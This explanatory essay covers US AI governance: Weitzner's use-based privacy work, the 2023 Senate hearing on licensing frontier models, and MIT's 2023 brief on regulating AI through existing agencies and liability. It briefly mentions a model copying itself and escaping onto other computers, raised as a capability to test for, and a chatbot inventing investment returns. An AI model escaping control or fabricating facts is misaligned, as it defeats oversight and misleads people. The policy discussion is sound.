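# Daniel Weitzner's case for governing AI through existing regulators

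## Weitzner's work before 2023 and how the United States regulates by sector

Debate about how the United States should govern artificial intelligence (AI) often centers on whether to create a new agency or rely on existing regulators and courts. Under the second approach, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee AI in medicine, financial regulators would oversee AI in lending and trading, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would pursue companies whose AI products deceive consumers, and anyone harmed by an AI system could sue. The proposal for a new agency came to prominence in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.

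By 2023, Daniel Weitzner, a lawyer and internet-policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had worked for about thirty years on how the law should treat the internet. His work favored rules on how companies use information over limits on who may hold it, and his best-known policy project left enforcement to an existing agency. His works and remarks most relevant to the choice between existing regulators and a new agency date from 2007 to 2019. None of them discusses a licensing agency for AI, so reading them as a case against one is an inference.

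Weitzner was deputy policy director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, and in 1994 became one of the five founders of the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to the center's Senate testimony, *Consumer Data Privacy* (2018). He later directed policy at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the Web, and joined the Commerce Department under President Obama, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Daniel J. Weitzner*, a biography from his time at the White House. From March 2011 to August 2012 he was the White House's Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Internet Policy. MIT's profile, *Danny Weitzner*, lists him as a senior research scientist at its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and founding director of its Internet Policy Research Initiative.

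### Who regulates what, and when

No single US agency regulates technology. Which regulator has authority depends mostly on what a product is for and who sells it, and regulators differ a good deal in when they step in.

The FDA relies heavily on prior approval, meaning a product needs permission before anyone may sell it. A company with a new drug for high blood pressure must run clinical trials, submit the results, and wait until the agency finds the drug safe and effective for that condition. The approval covers only the stated use, so the company may not advertise the same pill for migraine without new evidence.

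The FTC mostly acts after a company seems to have broken a rule. Its main power is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Because the ban covers most of the economy, the FTC is a sector regulator only in a loose sense. Anyone can launch a website without the FTC's permission, but if the owner promises to keep customers' data private and then sells it, the FTC can bring a case for deception. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises, and the company settled by accepting an order on its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order.

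Financial regulators supervise firms continuously. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, review a bank's loans, capital and risk controls at regular intervals and can tell the bank to fix a weak control before any depositor loses money.

Courts act last, and only when someone sues. They apply liability rules, which decide who must pay when a product or an act causes harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, describes one such ruling in *The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Privacy of Your Credit Report*. In 2016, a court found the data company Lexis negligent over an inaccurate report because Lexis had not followed reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy.

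Someone can prefer existing regulators without wanting to wait until harm occurs, because some of these regulators already require approval in advance. The FDA can withhold permission to sell a product, and a bank needs a charter before it can open. These approvals cover a product with a stated use or a firm in a particular business. A license for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time) would instead depend on what the system can do, before anyone has settled what it is for.

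Privacy law follows the same division by sector. Separate federal statutes cover health records, education, communications, financial services and children's data online, and the FTC's general power covers much of the rest of the internet. Weitzner defended this arrangement while in office. At a US Chamber of Commerce event, he said that the country had benefited from privacy rules designed for particular sectors rather than one overarching European-style law, according to Nextgov's *White House 'won't wait' for Congress to protect online consumer privacy* (2011). He added that existing rules fell short for consumers online.

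### Rules on use: "Information Accountability"

The theory behind Weitzner's approach to privacy predates his time in the White House. In the slides for an MIT talk, *Information Accountability*, Weitzner (2007) wrote that people care about how others use information, not about who has access to it. A longer version, also titled *Information Accountability*, appeared the next year in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. In it, Weitzner, Abelson, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2008) criticized what they called a "hide-it-or-lose-it" attitude, in which policymakers try to stop information from getting out and have little to offer once it has. Weitzner and his colleagues thought copying had become too easy for this to work. They added that software can infer private facts from public ones, in which case locking up any single record achieves little.

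Their main example is a woman called Alice, whose three-year-old has a severe chronic illness. Alice buys books about the illness, searches the Web and joins a support group for parents. She then applies for a job and is rejected, and she suspects that a background check flagged her as likely to bring high health costs. Weitzner and his co-authors argue that the harm came from the employer's decision to reject her, whereas a policy of secrecy would focus on whether the bookseller or the chat service leaked her data. Alice may well want other parents to know about her child, so forcing her to hide the illness would also be a loss to her.

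In the article, Weitzner and his co-authors were also skeptical of consent. In the late 1990s the World Wide Web Consortium had developed the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a system that would let people make a privacy choice for every request for their data. The group, which included Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, concluded that so many choices would overwhelm anyone. They argued that people should not have to agree in advance to complex policies whose results they cannot predict.

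As a legal model they proposed the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs the companies that compile credit histories. As they describe it, the Act works in roughly this way:

- A credit bureau may collect and analyze data almost without limit in order to produce a credit score.
- Lenders and employers may use the result for credit and employment decisions, but nobody may use it for marketing.
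- Consumers may see their own files. A lender that refuses a loan must point to the data behind the refusal.
- A consumer who finds an error can demand a correction, and a bureau that fails to make it faces financial penalties.

According to the article, computer systems would need three new features to extend this elsewhere: logs that record each significant use of data, a common language for writing rules that software can read, and tools that check the logged uses against those rules. The authors argued that most people obey most laws because they know the rules and expect consequences "after the fact", and that technology should support that habit. They did not expect to end all misuse, and they rejected perfect compliance as a standard for judging a law.

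This is a case for after-the-fact enforcement, but it depends on duties that begin earlier. Alice only suspects what happened to her, and unless the employer had to keep a record of what it looked at, she has no evidence to take to a court or an agency. Weitzner also wanted the limits themselves to have legal force. *Beyond Secrecy* (Weitzner, 2007) ends by calling for "usage restrictions established in law and supported by technology".

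The strength of the model depends on how well credit reporting has worked. The 2008 article counts the Act as a success over almost forty years. Hoofnagle (2013), in *How the FCRA Regulates Big Data*, disagreed, finding that the Act's rules on use brought more transparency and due process but did not create adequate accountability. The Lexis ruling fits either reading, since the injured person had a remedy but the inaccurate report still went out. The 2017 breach at Equifax, one of the large credit bureaus, seems harder to reconcile with the model. It exposed identity information on almost 146 million Americans, many of whom had never dealt with the company. A rule on permitted uses binds lenders and employers but does not deter thieves, who have more to steal when the law lets bureaus collect data freely.

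### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

At the White House, Weitzner worked on the gap he had described to the Chamber of Commerce. That work led to *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012), a White House policy report built around a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. MIT's profile credits Weitzner with responsibility for the report, while Cameron Kerry, another Obama administration official, says he himself led the task force that developed it. The report was a joint product, so it shows what Weitzner was willing to develop with others but may differ from what he would have written alone.

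The document lists seven rights: individual control, transparency, respect for context, security, access and accuracy, focused collection, and accountability. Some of this fits poorly with the 2008 article. "Focused collection" means reasonable limits on what companies gather, which Weitzner and his co-authors had called insufficient. Weitzner also told reporters that individual control was "principle No. 1", according to an NPR story that WAMC (2012) carried. Other passages are much closer to his earlier view. For data that one company passes to another, for instance, the White House emphasized whether the recipient's use fits the context.

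The administration wanted codes of conduct to add detail to these general rights. An office of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), would bring companies, privacy groups and others together to write a code for a particular business, such as mobile apps. Companies could then adopt the code or ignore it, and the White House acknowledged that there was "no Federal regulation at the end of the process." But a company that publicly adopted the code was making a promise, and the FTC could treat breaking it as deception under Section 5.

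The administration therefore also asked Congress for a law that would apply the seven rights to businesses that no federal privacy statute covered, and let the FTC and state attorneys general enforce them directly. Existing statutes for health, finance and other sectors would mostly stay as they were. The plan thus kept the sector regulators, added a general baseline, and gave the new work to existing agencies. It could be read as a template for AI, though Weitzner did not draw that comparison at the time.

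Congress never passed the law. The White House released its bill, the *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* (2015), only in February 2015. Technology companies immediately said it would hurt innovation, and privacy groups said it did not go far enough (Rampton, *White House releases draft bill to protect consumer data privacy*, Reuters, 2015). Four years after the original announcement, Singer found in *Federal Efforts In Data Privacy Move Slowly* that the effort had produced few new controls for consumers. A House panel held a hearing on a Republican privacy proposal in June 2026 (*Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, Roll Call, 2026), but by September experts thought it highly unlikely that any federal privacy law would pass that year (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026).

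The codes did little better. The first, on mobile apps, produced a short standard privacy notice, and Carson reported in *Can a Facial Recognition Code of Conduct Be Built* that most participants thought the process fruitful. Talks on the second, on facial recognition, began in February 2014. In June 2015 all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout walked out, giving their reasons in a joint statement published by EFF (2015). One of them, writing for the Consumer Federation of America (2015), called the process "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business. The remaining participants stopped in June 2016. NTIA's official record, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, shows that a group of them agreed on a list of best practices instead of the enforceable code NTIA had set out to produce.

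After leaving office, Weitzner continued to defend the American system. In 2013, as an adviser to a business-friendly privacy coalition, he said that the FTC already held US companies legally accountable for strong privacy practices. In the article that reported this, Mother Jones' *Ex-White House Official Joins Group Fighting “Excessive” Online Privacy Laws* (2013), Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union agreed that the FTC had enforced its mandate aggressively. But he noted that the mandate covers only deceit and unfairness, and that no basic law governed what companies could collect or how long they could keep it. EPIC (2019) later told the Senate that the FTC rarely enforced the terms of its settlements with companies.

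Kerry's criticism is the more interesting one because it comes from someone who had built the same policy. Kerry (2018) argued in *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today* that reacting to abuses after the fact "does not provide enough guardrails" when technology operates at such scale, and that the boundaries between sectors had stopped making sense. In Kerry's example, federal health-privacy law protects heart-rate data from a smart watch when the wearer shares them with a doctor, but not when the same data go to a fitness app. AI that serves many purposes seems likely to raise the same problem, though Kerry was writing about personal data.

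This history probably counts less against existing regulators than it first appears to. The FTC could enforce only the promises that companies chose to make, because Congress never gave it the stronger powers that the plan assumed. The episode is good evidence against voluntary codes, but it also shows that Congress may not pass the legislation needed to fill gaps between sectors.

### The MIT conference of January 2019

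Weitzner spoke about AI itself at the first MIT AI Policy Congress, which his initiative co-hosted on January 15, 2019. MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress* reports that he opened the event by describing the task as finding both innovations that bring broad benefits and tools and laws that advance fairness, human rights and inclusion. In MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*, from the same week, he says he hopes policymakers will see that AI is not "some immovable object" and that government can help shape it. He told the *New York Times* that if people are to trust the technology, "government has to play a role".

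R. David Edelman, not Weitzner, raised the idea that different fields need different AI rules. Edelman, a colleague at the initiative and a former adviser to President Obama, observed in closing that policy consists of "very different bodies of law" and wondered whether AI issues might be better handled separately in medicine, criminal justice or transportation. He also doubted that "AI governance" was the right frame, since all governance might soon involve AI.

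Weitzner's most specific remark concerned medical data. Tom Price, a former secretary of health and human services, had called de-identified records the key to progress, and MIT researchers in the audience replied that making patient data truly anonymous is virtually impossible. Weitzner suggested agreeing instead on "the permissible uses and the impermissible uses" of the data and holding people accountable for them, which is almost the same argument as in the 2008 article. He did not extend it to AI at the conference, but doing so would mean regulating what a hospital or an insurer does with a model rather than who may build one. A legislature can list the handful of uses for credit reports, on which he originally based the argument, but it cannot do the same for a general-purpose AI system.

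## The 2023 dispute over a licensing agency for AI

By the spring of 2023, millions of people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose AI system, for purposes nobody had listed in advance. On May 16, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee met to discuss rules for such systems. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, played a clone of his own voice reading remarks ChatGPT had written. He said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now faced the same choice with AI.

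Senators of both parties shared that regret, which probably helps explain why licensing got such a friendly reception. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. But existing agencies had already promised to crack down on AI products that broke civil-rights or consumer-protection law, as Fortune (2023) reported.

### What the witnesses proposed

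Altman's opening statement suggested licensing and testing requirements for both the development and the release of models above a threshold of capability, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He gave a fuller version in reply to Senator John Kennedy, in an exchange that HygoNews transcribed. It had three parts:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the license away from a company that broke the safety standards.
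- The standards would center on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
- Independent experts, in addition to the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Under this plan, a company building a model well beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, would need a license, and outside auditors would check the model's test results before its release. A startup with a tax-advice chatbot built on a much weaker model would not need one. Altman told the senators that the easiest way to set the threshold would be by the amount of computing power used in training, but that he would rather base it on capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents.

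Senator Lindsey Graham compared the idea to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked whether an agency should be able to put an AI company out of business by withdrawing its license, and Altman agreed that it should.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a persistent critic of AI's reliability, also supported creating a new agency. Durbin asked him which existing agency could meet the challenge. Marcus replied that many could respond "in some ways", naming the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization. He thought there were too many risks, and the technology was moving too fast, for each agency to handle its own share. Gorrell reports in *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing* that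 Marcus recommended three steps: a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, a nimble monitoring agency able to recall products, and money for safety research.

Marcus wanted licensing to cover many more systems than Altman did. In written answers after the hearing, Marcus (2023) called for licensing and watermarking "all deployed generative AI systems", which would include the tax-advice chatbot, so that investigators could trace harms.

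Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define which uses are high-risk and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to assess the effects on the public, including bias. An employer's résumé-screening tool might well need such an assessment, while a tool for writing party invitations would not, even if both ran on the same language model.

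Graham pressed Montgomery on whether the country needed an agency for AI. "I don't think so," she said, adding that the country should build on the regulators already in place. She conceded that some AI tools might need a license. Of the three witnesses, she was the closest to Weitzner's earlier case for rules on use. But her plan needed new legislation, because no existing statute contained its list of high-risk uses or its duty to assess them.

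The witnesses were less divided over liability. Graham pointed out that someone hurt by a faulty ladder can sue its maker, and asked whether the same held for AI. Altman said that the legal question was beyond his expertise but that companies should bear clear responsibility. All three agreed that Congress should not repeat its experience with Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Montgomery said IBM wanted liability to depend on whether a company had taken reasonable care. In his written answers, Marcus asked for a new framework, arguing that existing law had not anticipated systems that can cause large-scale harm with little transparency. He wanted companies to answer for indirect harms too, such as when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of bots.

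### The bills and frameworks of 2023

The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Several proposals followed within months, but they differed on what the agency would regulate.

Michael Bennet introduced a bill, the Digital Platform Commission Act, for a new agency to oversee AI and digital platforms, as TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue* reported. On the podcast Technically Optimistic, Bennet compared the agency to the FDA and the FCC, which Congress created when it realized it could not regulate a new technology itself. In July, Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill for a commission that would license the largest online platforms. Both bills grew out of older worries about social media and search, so neither proposed quite the agency Altman had described.

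The September framework from Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, came much closer. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A license would have required companies to test models before deployment and report incidents afterward. The framework would also have let injured people sue, so it combined a licensing agency with liability rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing in high-risk cases and compared it to a driver's license, according to Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high risk AI models* (2023). Blumenthal hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year, but Congress enacted none of these proposals.

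Meanwhile, the executive branch was asking the broader question of how to hold AI systems accountable. In April the NTIA, the Commerce Department office that had run the privacy-code talks, requested comments on this question and received roughly 1,447, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Weitzner does not appear to have taken a public position on an AI agency, licensing or AI liability from 2023 onward, so the arguments in this dispute can't be attributed to him.

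### Knowledge of a field and knowledge of AI

Opponents of a new agency relied heavily on the argument that existing agencies already had the relevant expertise. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* that dozens of agencies already had knowledge of AI's applications. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, stated its view in the title of *There is no master regulator for all human decision making* (2023), which added that regulators had adapted to the internet as new risks emerged.

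FDA reviewers know how to weigh missed cases against false alarms in hospital software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Staff at a general AI agency would have to learn this, as well as the equivalent for mortgages and aircraft.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that existing regulators also have a record with AI. For years before ChatGPT, they applied sector rules to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because no regulator is as obviously responsible for a general language model. A predictive system usually has one job, so a model that scores loan applicants, for example, clearly falls under lending regulators.

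An agency can understand sepsis without knowing how to test a language model. In the podcast episode *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), Wheeler said that current agencies lack the culture, structure and personnel needed to regulate AI. Supporters of those agencies partly agreed. The Center for Data Innovation asked Congress to increase regulators' technical expertise and to have agencies write AI strategies for their sectors, and the experts in TechTarget's article wanted agencies to start by reviewing their own capacity.

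The argument from expertise is convincing about who should decide whether the sepsis software is good enough to sell, but much less so about who should examine the underlying model. If the FDA, the bank regulators and the FTC each test the same model, they will duplicate one another's work and compete for the same small pool of specialists. A central technical office could do the testing and share the results without needing the power to license anyone.

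### Uses and capabilities

Montgomery mainly argued that regulators should act "at the point of risk", which she described as the point where technology meets society. This seems right for many harms. A model can do little damage when it drafts a birthday message but a lot when it advises a patient on drug doses, and a license for the model covers both uses in the same way.

Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* traced the disagreement to different beliefs about where the danger lies. On this account, Altman wanted to license models because he feared that a sufficiently powerful one could turn on humanity, while IBM and the European Union focused on how people use AI in particular sectors. This describes the two camps fairly, but the case for licensing does not depend on that fear, because a model that copies itself onto other people's computers is a problem whatever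 its customers wanted it for.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from July 2023, gives more ordinary reasons to regulate the model itself. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after deploying it, and capabilities can spread quickly to other people. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, a rule on permitted uses will restrain hospitals and universities but not the amateur. The Equifax breach exposed a similar weakness in the law on credit reports.

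IBM's plan had a second gap because it governed only deployment. A rule on uses doesn't cover a model still in testing, which has no customers and no intended purpose. In October 2026, after AI companies' experiments had led to cyberattacks, MacCarthy and Beier argued in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the law should cover development, because the models involved had not yet reached the public.

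Altman's proposal might have partly closed this gap. His opening statement covered development as well as release, but the tests he described to Kennedy were for a model to pass before deployment. A company could run a dangerous experiment on its own computers without breaking any rule, unless the license also set conditions for work inside the laboratory.

Regulating AI's development does not require treating AI as a special case. In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, Alexander Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejects the idea that AI needs an entirely new policy vocabulary. But he wants incentives, safeguards and accountability to shape how companies develop the technology as well as how they deploy it.

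### Reach, delay and competition

The R Street Institute objected that an agency with authority over all uses of AI would regulate the whole economy and become "a shadow legislator". This is a serious objection to Marcus's written proposal, under which even a small shop with its own chatbot might need a license. It is a much weaker objection to Altman's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors but does not regulate the safety of household appliances, and an agency for frontier models could similarly license a few developers and leave medical products to the FDA.

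Some overlap would remain. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* raises the question of how a new agency would interact with existing ones, which already have authority over specific applications. Retraining a model to satisfy the licensing agency might, for example, make a diagnostic tool built on it less accurate, and the FDA would then have to review the tool again. Congress could address this by writing into law a duty to notify other regulators.

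A new agency would also take time to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. The bureau inherited powers and staff from other regulators, whereas an AI agency would have to hire many of its specialists from the companies it oversaw or compete with those companies to hire them.

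Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called starting with existing laws "the more straightforward path", according to the AI Now Institute's *How judges, not politicians, could dictate America's AI rules*. The FTC could take a company to court immediately, and the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked it in March 2023 to investigate OpenAI. That speed is a good reason to use existing law first, but it doesn't justify never building anything else, since an agency that Congress approved in 2023 could plausibly have been operating by 2026.

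Critics immediately worried that licensing would hurt competition. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technologist at the Mercatus Center, told the Washington Examiner that startups might not have the time or money for the legal process that a new agency would bring. Other critics thought licensing would put the United States at a disadvantage to China. A high threshold for requiring a license would exempt most startups, but not the few trying to catch up with OpenAI, which matter most for competition at the frontier.

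Licensed companies might also come to influence the agency, a problem known as regulatory capture. The Conversation's *How can Congress regulate AI* makes this argument and suggests that the government license auditors instead of AI companies. Suspicion is reasonable when a market leader asks for a license requirement, but IBM had interests too. It sells mainly to other businesses, and Montgomery mentioned at the hearing that it had developed technology for documenting a model's training data. Transparency rules would make that technology more valuable.

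Regulatory capture is an awkward argument for anyone who prefers sector regulators. The R Street Institute says the risk is highest for rule-making agencies that oversee a single industry, because agency and industry share an interest in avoiding disruption. An AI agency would fit that description, but so do the bank regulators and, to a large extent, the FDA. If the reasoning is sound, it favors the FTC and the courts, which deal with many industries, over both a new agency and the sector regulators.

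### A dedicated regulator without licenses

Wheeler (2023) objected more broadly that piecemeal action by separate agencies does not add up to a national policy. He made this case in *The three challenges of AI regulation*, which Brookings published a month after the hearing. He wanted an agency with AI "front and center" in its remit, rather than added to existing authority. He also wanted the agency to avoid old-fashioned micromanagement so that it could keep pace with the technology. He warned that without such an agency, the companies would make their own rules, as they had for online platforms.

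Some of this is an argument for coordination, which a White House office could provide without a new regulator. His point about priorities is harder to answer. Bank examiners exist to keep banks sound, and when money or staff run short, they will presumably protect that work before they study language models. Noticing dangers that fall outside every sector would then be nobody's main job. That November, a committee at MIT sought a compromise in which existing regulators would do most of the regulating alongside a narrow new agency, according to MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI*.

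A new regulator does not have to issue licenses. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but supports a dedicated regulator that would write and enforce technical and behavioral standards for developing and operating AI. Car safety already works roughly this way in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. The agency can order a recall if a car is defective.

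An AI company under such a system could release a model without waiting for permission, but it would break the law if it skipped a required test. Startups would avoid a licensing delay but would still have to pay for testing. Because the standards would cover development, the regulator could in principle also set rules for experiments on unreleased models, which IBM's plan did not cover.

The public would lose the protection of making a company prove its case first. The AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do* identifies this as a main lesson of the FDA's drug approvals. The idea still has supporters. In September, Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* that Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, wants an "FDA for AI".

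The value of that protection depends largely on whether anyone can undo the harm. A carmaker can replace a faulty airbag, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. But once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, or a model has copied itself elsewhere, a recall order cannot retrieve the copies.

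## How the approach would work: MIT's policy brief of November 2023

*A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for governing AI mainly through existing regulators and liability law. Dan Huttenlocher was dean of MIT's college of computing, Asu Ozdaglar was its deputy dean, and David Goldston ran the university's Washington office. Weitzner did not co-write the brief or sit on the 13-member MIT committee that advised them, so the brief is not evidence of his views. The closest connection seems to be Hal Abelson, who co-wrote Weitzner's 2008 article and, according to MIT's *AI Policy Briefs*, a companion brief on AI in schools.

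The three authors thought existing law needed improvement. They wrote that it was unclear whether and how the law applied to AI, and that companies had little incentive to look for faults in their own systems. They proposed extending existing law as far as possible and adding new measures only for what it could not cover.

### One set of rules for people and AI

The plan's basic rule is that the legal standards for an activity done without AI should also apply when people use AI to do it, and the same agency should enforce them. A bank that refuses a mortgage would face the same discrimination law whether a loan officer or a model had scored the application. The rule would also bind governments, for example when a court uses software to help set bail.

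The brief's main reason for using existing regulators is that society has already identified many of its riskier activities and passed laws about them, so nobody has to draw up a new list for AI. The other aim is to stop companies from escaping a rule by handing the work to software. MIT EECS gives the example of impersonating a doctor, which is already illegal, so an AI system that prescribed medicine while posing as a doctor would break the same law.

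The rule can be hard to apply. Fraud, for instance, usually requires an intention to deceive, and a chatbot that invents an investment's past returns may not have one. Huttenlocher and his co-authors raise this problem and note that the people who build or use a system may have intentions even if the system does not, but they do not resolve it.

The rule is also awkward to apply to medicine, because state medical boards license the people who diagnose patients, while the FDA regulates the products they use. Read literally, the rule would put diagnostic AI under the medical boards, but the brief assigns it to the FDA. That makes sense for a tool that helps a doctor, but less sense for a system that diagnoses patients on its own.

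### Declared purposes and audits

Providers would have to declare a system's intended purpose before deploying it, so that regulators know which systems fall within their fields. Employment law would cover software that screens résumés, and the FDA would regulate software that looks for tumors.

Companies would write the list of permitted uses themselves, whereas Congress wrote it in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Weitzner took as his model. This gives a company some influence over who regulates it. A company might call its diagnostic tool a note-taking aid to try to avoid FDA regulation. Huttenlocher and his co-authors suggest that agencies could issue rules on how to describe a purpose, or that courts could decide case by case whether a description was adequate. They think relying on courts would be more flexible, but would work only if customers could make real demands of AI companies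 and enforce their contracts.

Audits would then test whether a system does what its provider claims, or whether its results are biased. The authors allow for audits both before and after deployment. An audit before deployment can catch a fault before it hurts anyone, but the test data may not resemble real life. For example, the candidates used to test hiring software may differ from the people who eventually apply. An audit after deployment can use data from real applicants, but the auditor may need the employer's confidential records.

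The brief also allows for several ways of getting companies to carry out audits. The government might require them for higher-risk uses such as healthcare. For other uses, customers might insist on them, or courts might treat a company more severely if its system failed to perform as claimed and it had skipped a proper audit. Relying on courts would require no official order, but it would have an effect only if injured people sued.

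The brief calls for public auditing standards because an audit is easy to rig. These standards might come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or from a nonprofit like the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The brief does not specify what result a system would need to pass.

### Responsibility in an AI stack

Many AI products consist of several systems built on one another, which the brief calls an AI stack. A hiring tool might run on GPT-4, for example. The company that provides the finished tool and the employer that uses it would be primarily responsible for how it works. The maker of a component might share responsibility if the component "does not perform as promised".

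Users would sometimes be to blame. The brief calls this a "fork in the toaster" situation, in which someone uses a product in a way that is clearly irresponsible or unintended. A user can be at fault only if the provider has spelled out the proper uses and put reasonable guardrails around the others, and if the danger is common knowledge. It would be unfair to blame someone for putting a fork in a toaster if few people understood toasters or electricity. The brief predicts that the standard will change as the public learns more about AI.

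In most cases the provider would have to prove that the user should have known the use was irresponsible, and that the provider could not have foreseen or prevented it. This is a heavier burden than in an ordinary American product-liability case, where the injured person has to prove that the product was defective. Read literally, the test would even make a toaster's manufacturer liable when a user is hurt by putting a fork in it, since anyone can foresee that misuse.

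### A missed diagnosis

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads patients' notes and test results and suggests diagnoses to doctors. A small company built the tool on a general language model that it rents from a large AI developer. The company declared that the tool's purpose is to help diagnose lung disease in adults. A patient has early lung cancer, but the tool does not suggest it. The doctor sends her home, and another hospital finds the cancer eight months later.

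**The FDA** would answer to Congress and the public for letting the tool onto the market, but the patient generally could not sue the agency over that decision. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to review such tools in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The agency's view of the stack is close to the MIT brief's. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device rather than the underlying model.

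The small company may not know enough about the model to do this well. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the model may shape safety-critical behavior while its developer keeps the details private. The FDA has suggested that developers could voluntarily give it such details in confidence. It has also asked how a device maker should detect changes to the model. If the developer updated the model after the FDA's review and the update made the tool worse at spotting lung cancer, the agency would have reviewed a version that no longer existed. By early November the FDA had received hundreds of comments but had yet to develop its policy, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

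The tool's maker would struggle to blame anyone else, because lung cancer falls within the purpose it declared. If the patient had been a child, the company could argue that the hospital had ignored the limit to adults. But it would also have to show that it could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse, and an age check is simple to build in.

**The hospital** would answer for how its staff used the tool, including whether the doctor should have ordered a scan anyway. It might well be the first to pay damages. According to *Explainability matters* (2025), it can be so hard to prove that an AI system was defective, and that the defect caused the harm, that a patient sues the doctor or hospital instead. The same paper suggests that doctors are legally safer following the tool's recommendation. Doctors who follow it for that reason will presumably catch fewer of its mistakes.

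The model's developer would share responsibility only if the model failed to do what the developer had promised. But Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell (2023) observe in *Large Language Models*, another companion brief, that developers of general models make few or no promises. A developer that had promised nothing about lung disease could say it had broken no promise. Huttenlocher and his co-authors advise companies to ask for enforceable guarantees, but a small company has little bargaining power against a frontier developer. Kim and colleagues would place responsibility on the company that deploys a general model in a regulated field, and leave to future law whether that company can recover money from the developer.

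European law depends less on promises. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove carelessness, to the makers of defective components and software. The paper also proposes that whoever controls the layer of the stack that failed should be liable for the failure. This seems a better rule for the hospital case, at least if an unannounced update caused the error, since only the developer could have prevented it. The rule is less useful if each layer worked as designed and the error came from how the layers interacted.

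Either rule requires someone to find out which layer failed. Kim and colleagues want a company that runs models in-house in a regulated field to keep copies of them for a set period so that investigators can examine them. Extending this duty to rented models would let an expert run the patient's records through the version the hospital used. The copies would serve much the same purpose as the logs in Weitzner's 2008 article.

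The MIT brief also does not discuss how FDA approval and liability affect each other. In a 2008 case about a Medtronic catheter, the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval process blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Most AI devices go through a lighter review that generally leaves such claims open. But if the FDA put the diagnostic tool through the full process, the patient could lose most of her case against the tool's maker.

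### Extra rules for general-purpose AI

The developer of a general-purpose system cannot list everything people will do with it. Huttenlocher and his co-authors therefore suggest some further duties that the government could impose on such developers:

- They could have to disclose whether they intend certain uses, such as giving medical advice.
- They could have to build guardrails against unintended uses, which regulators might specify.
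- They could have to monitor how people use the system and report problems, as drug companies often must once a medicine is on sale.
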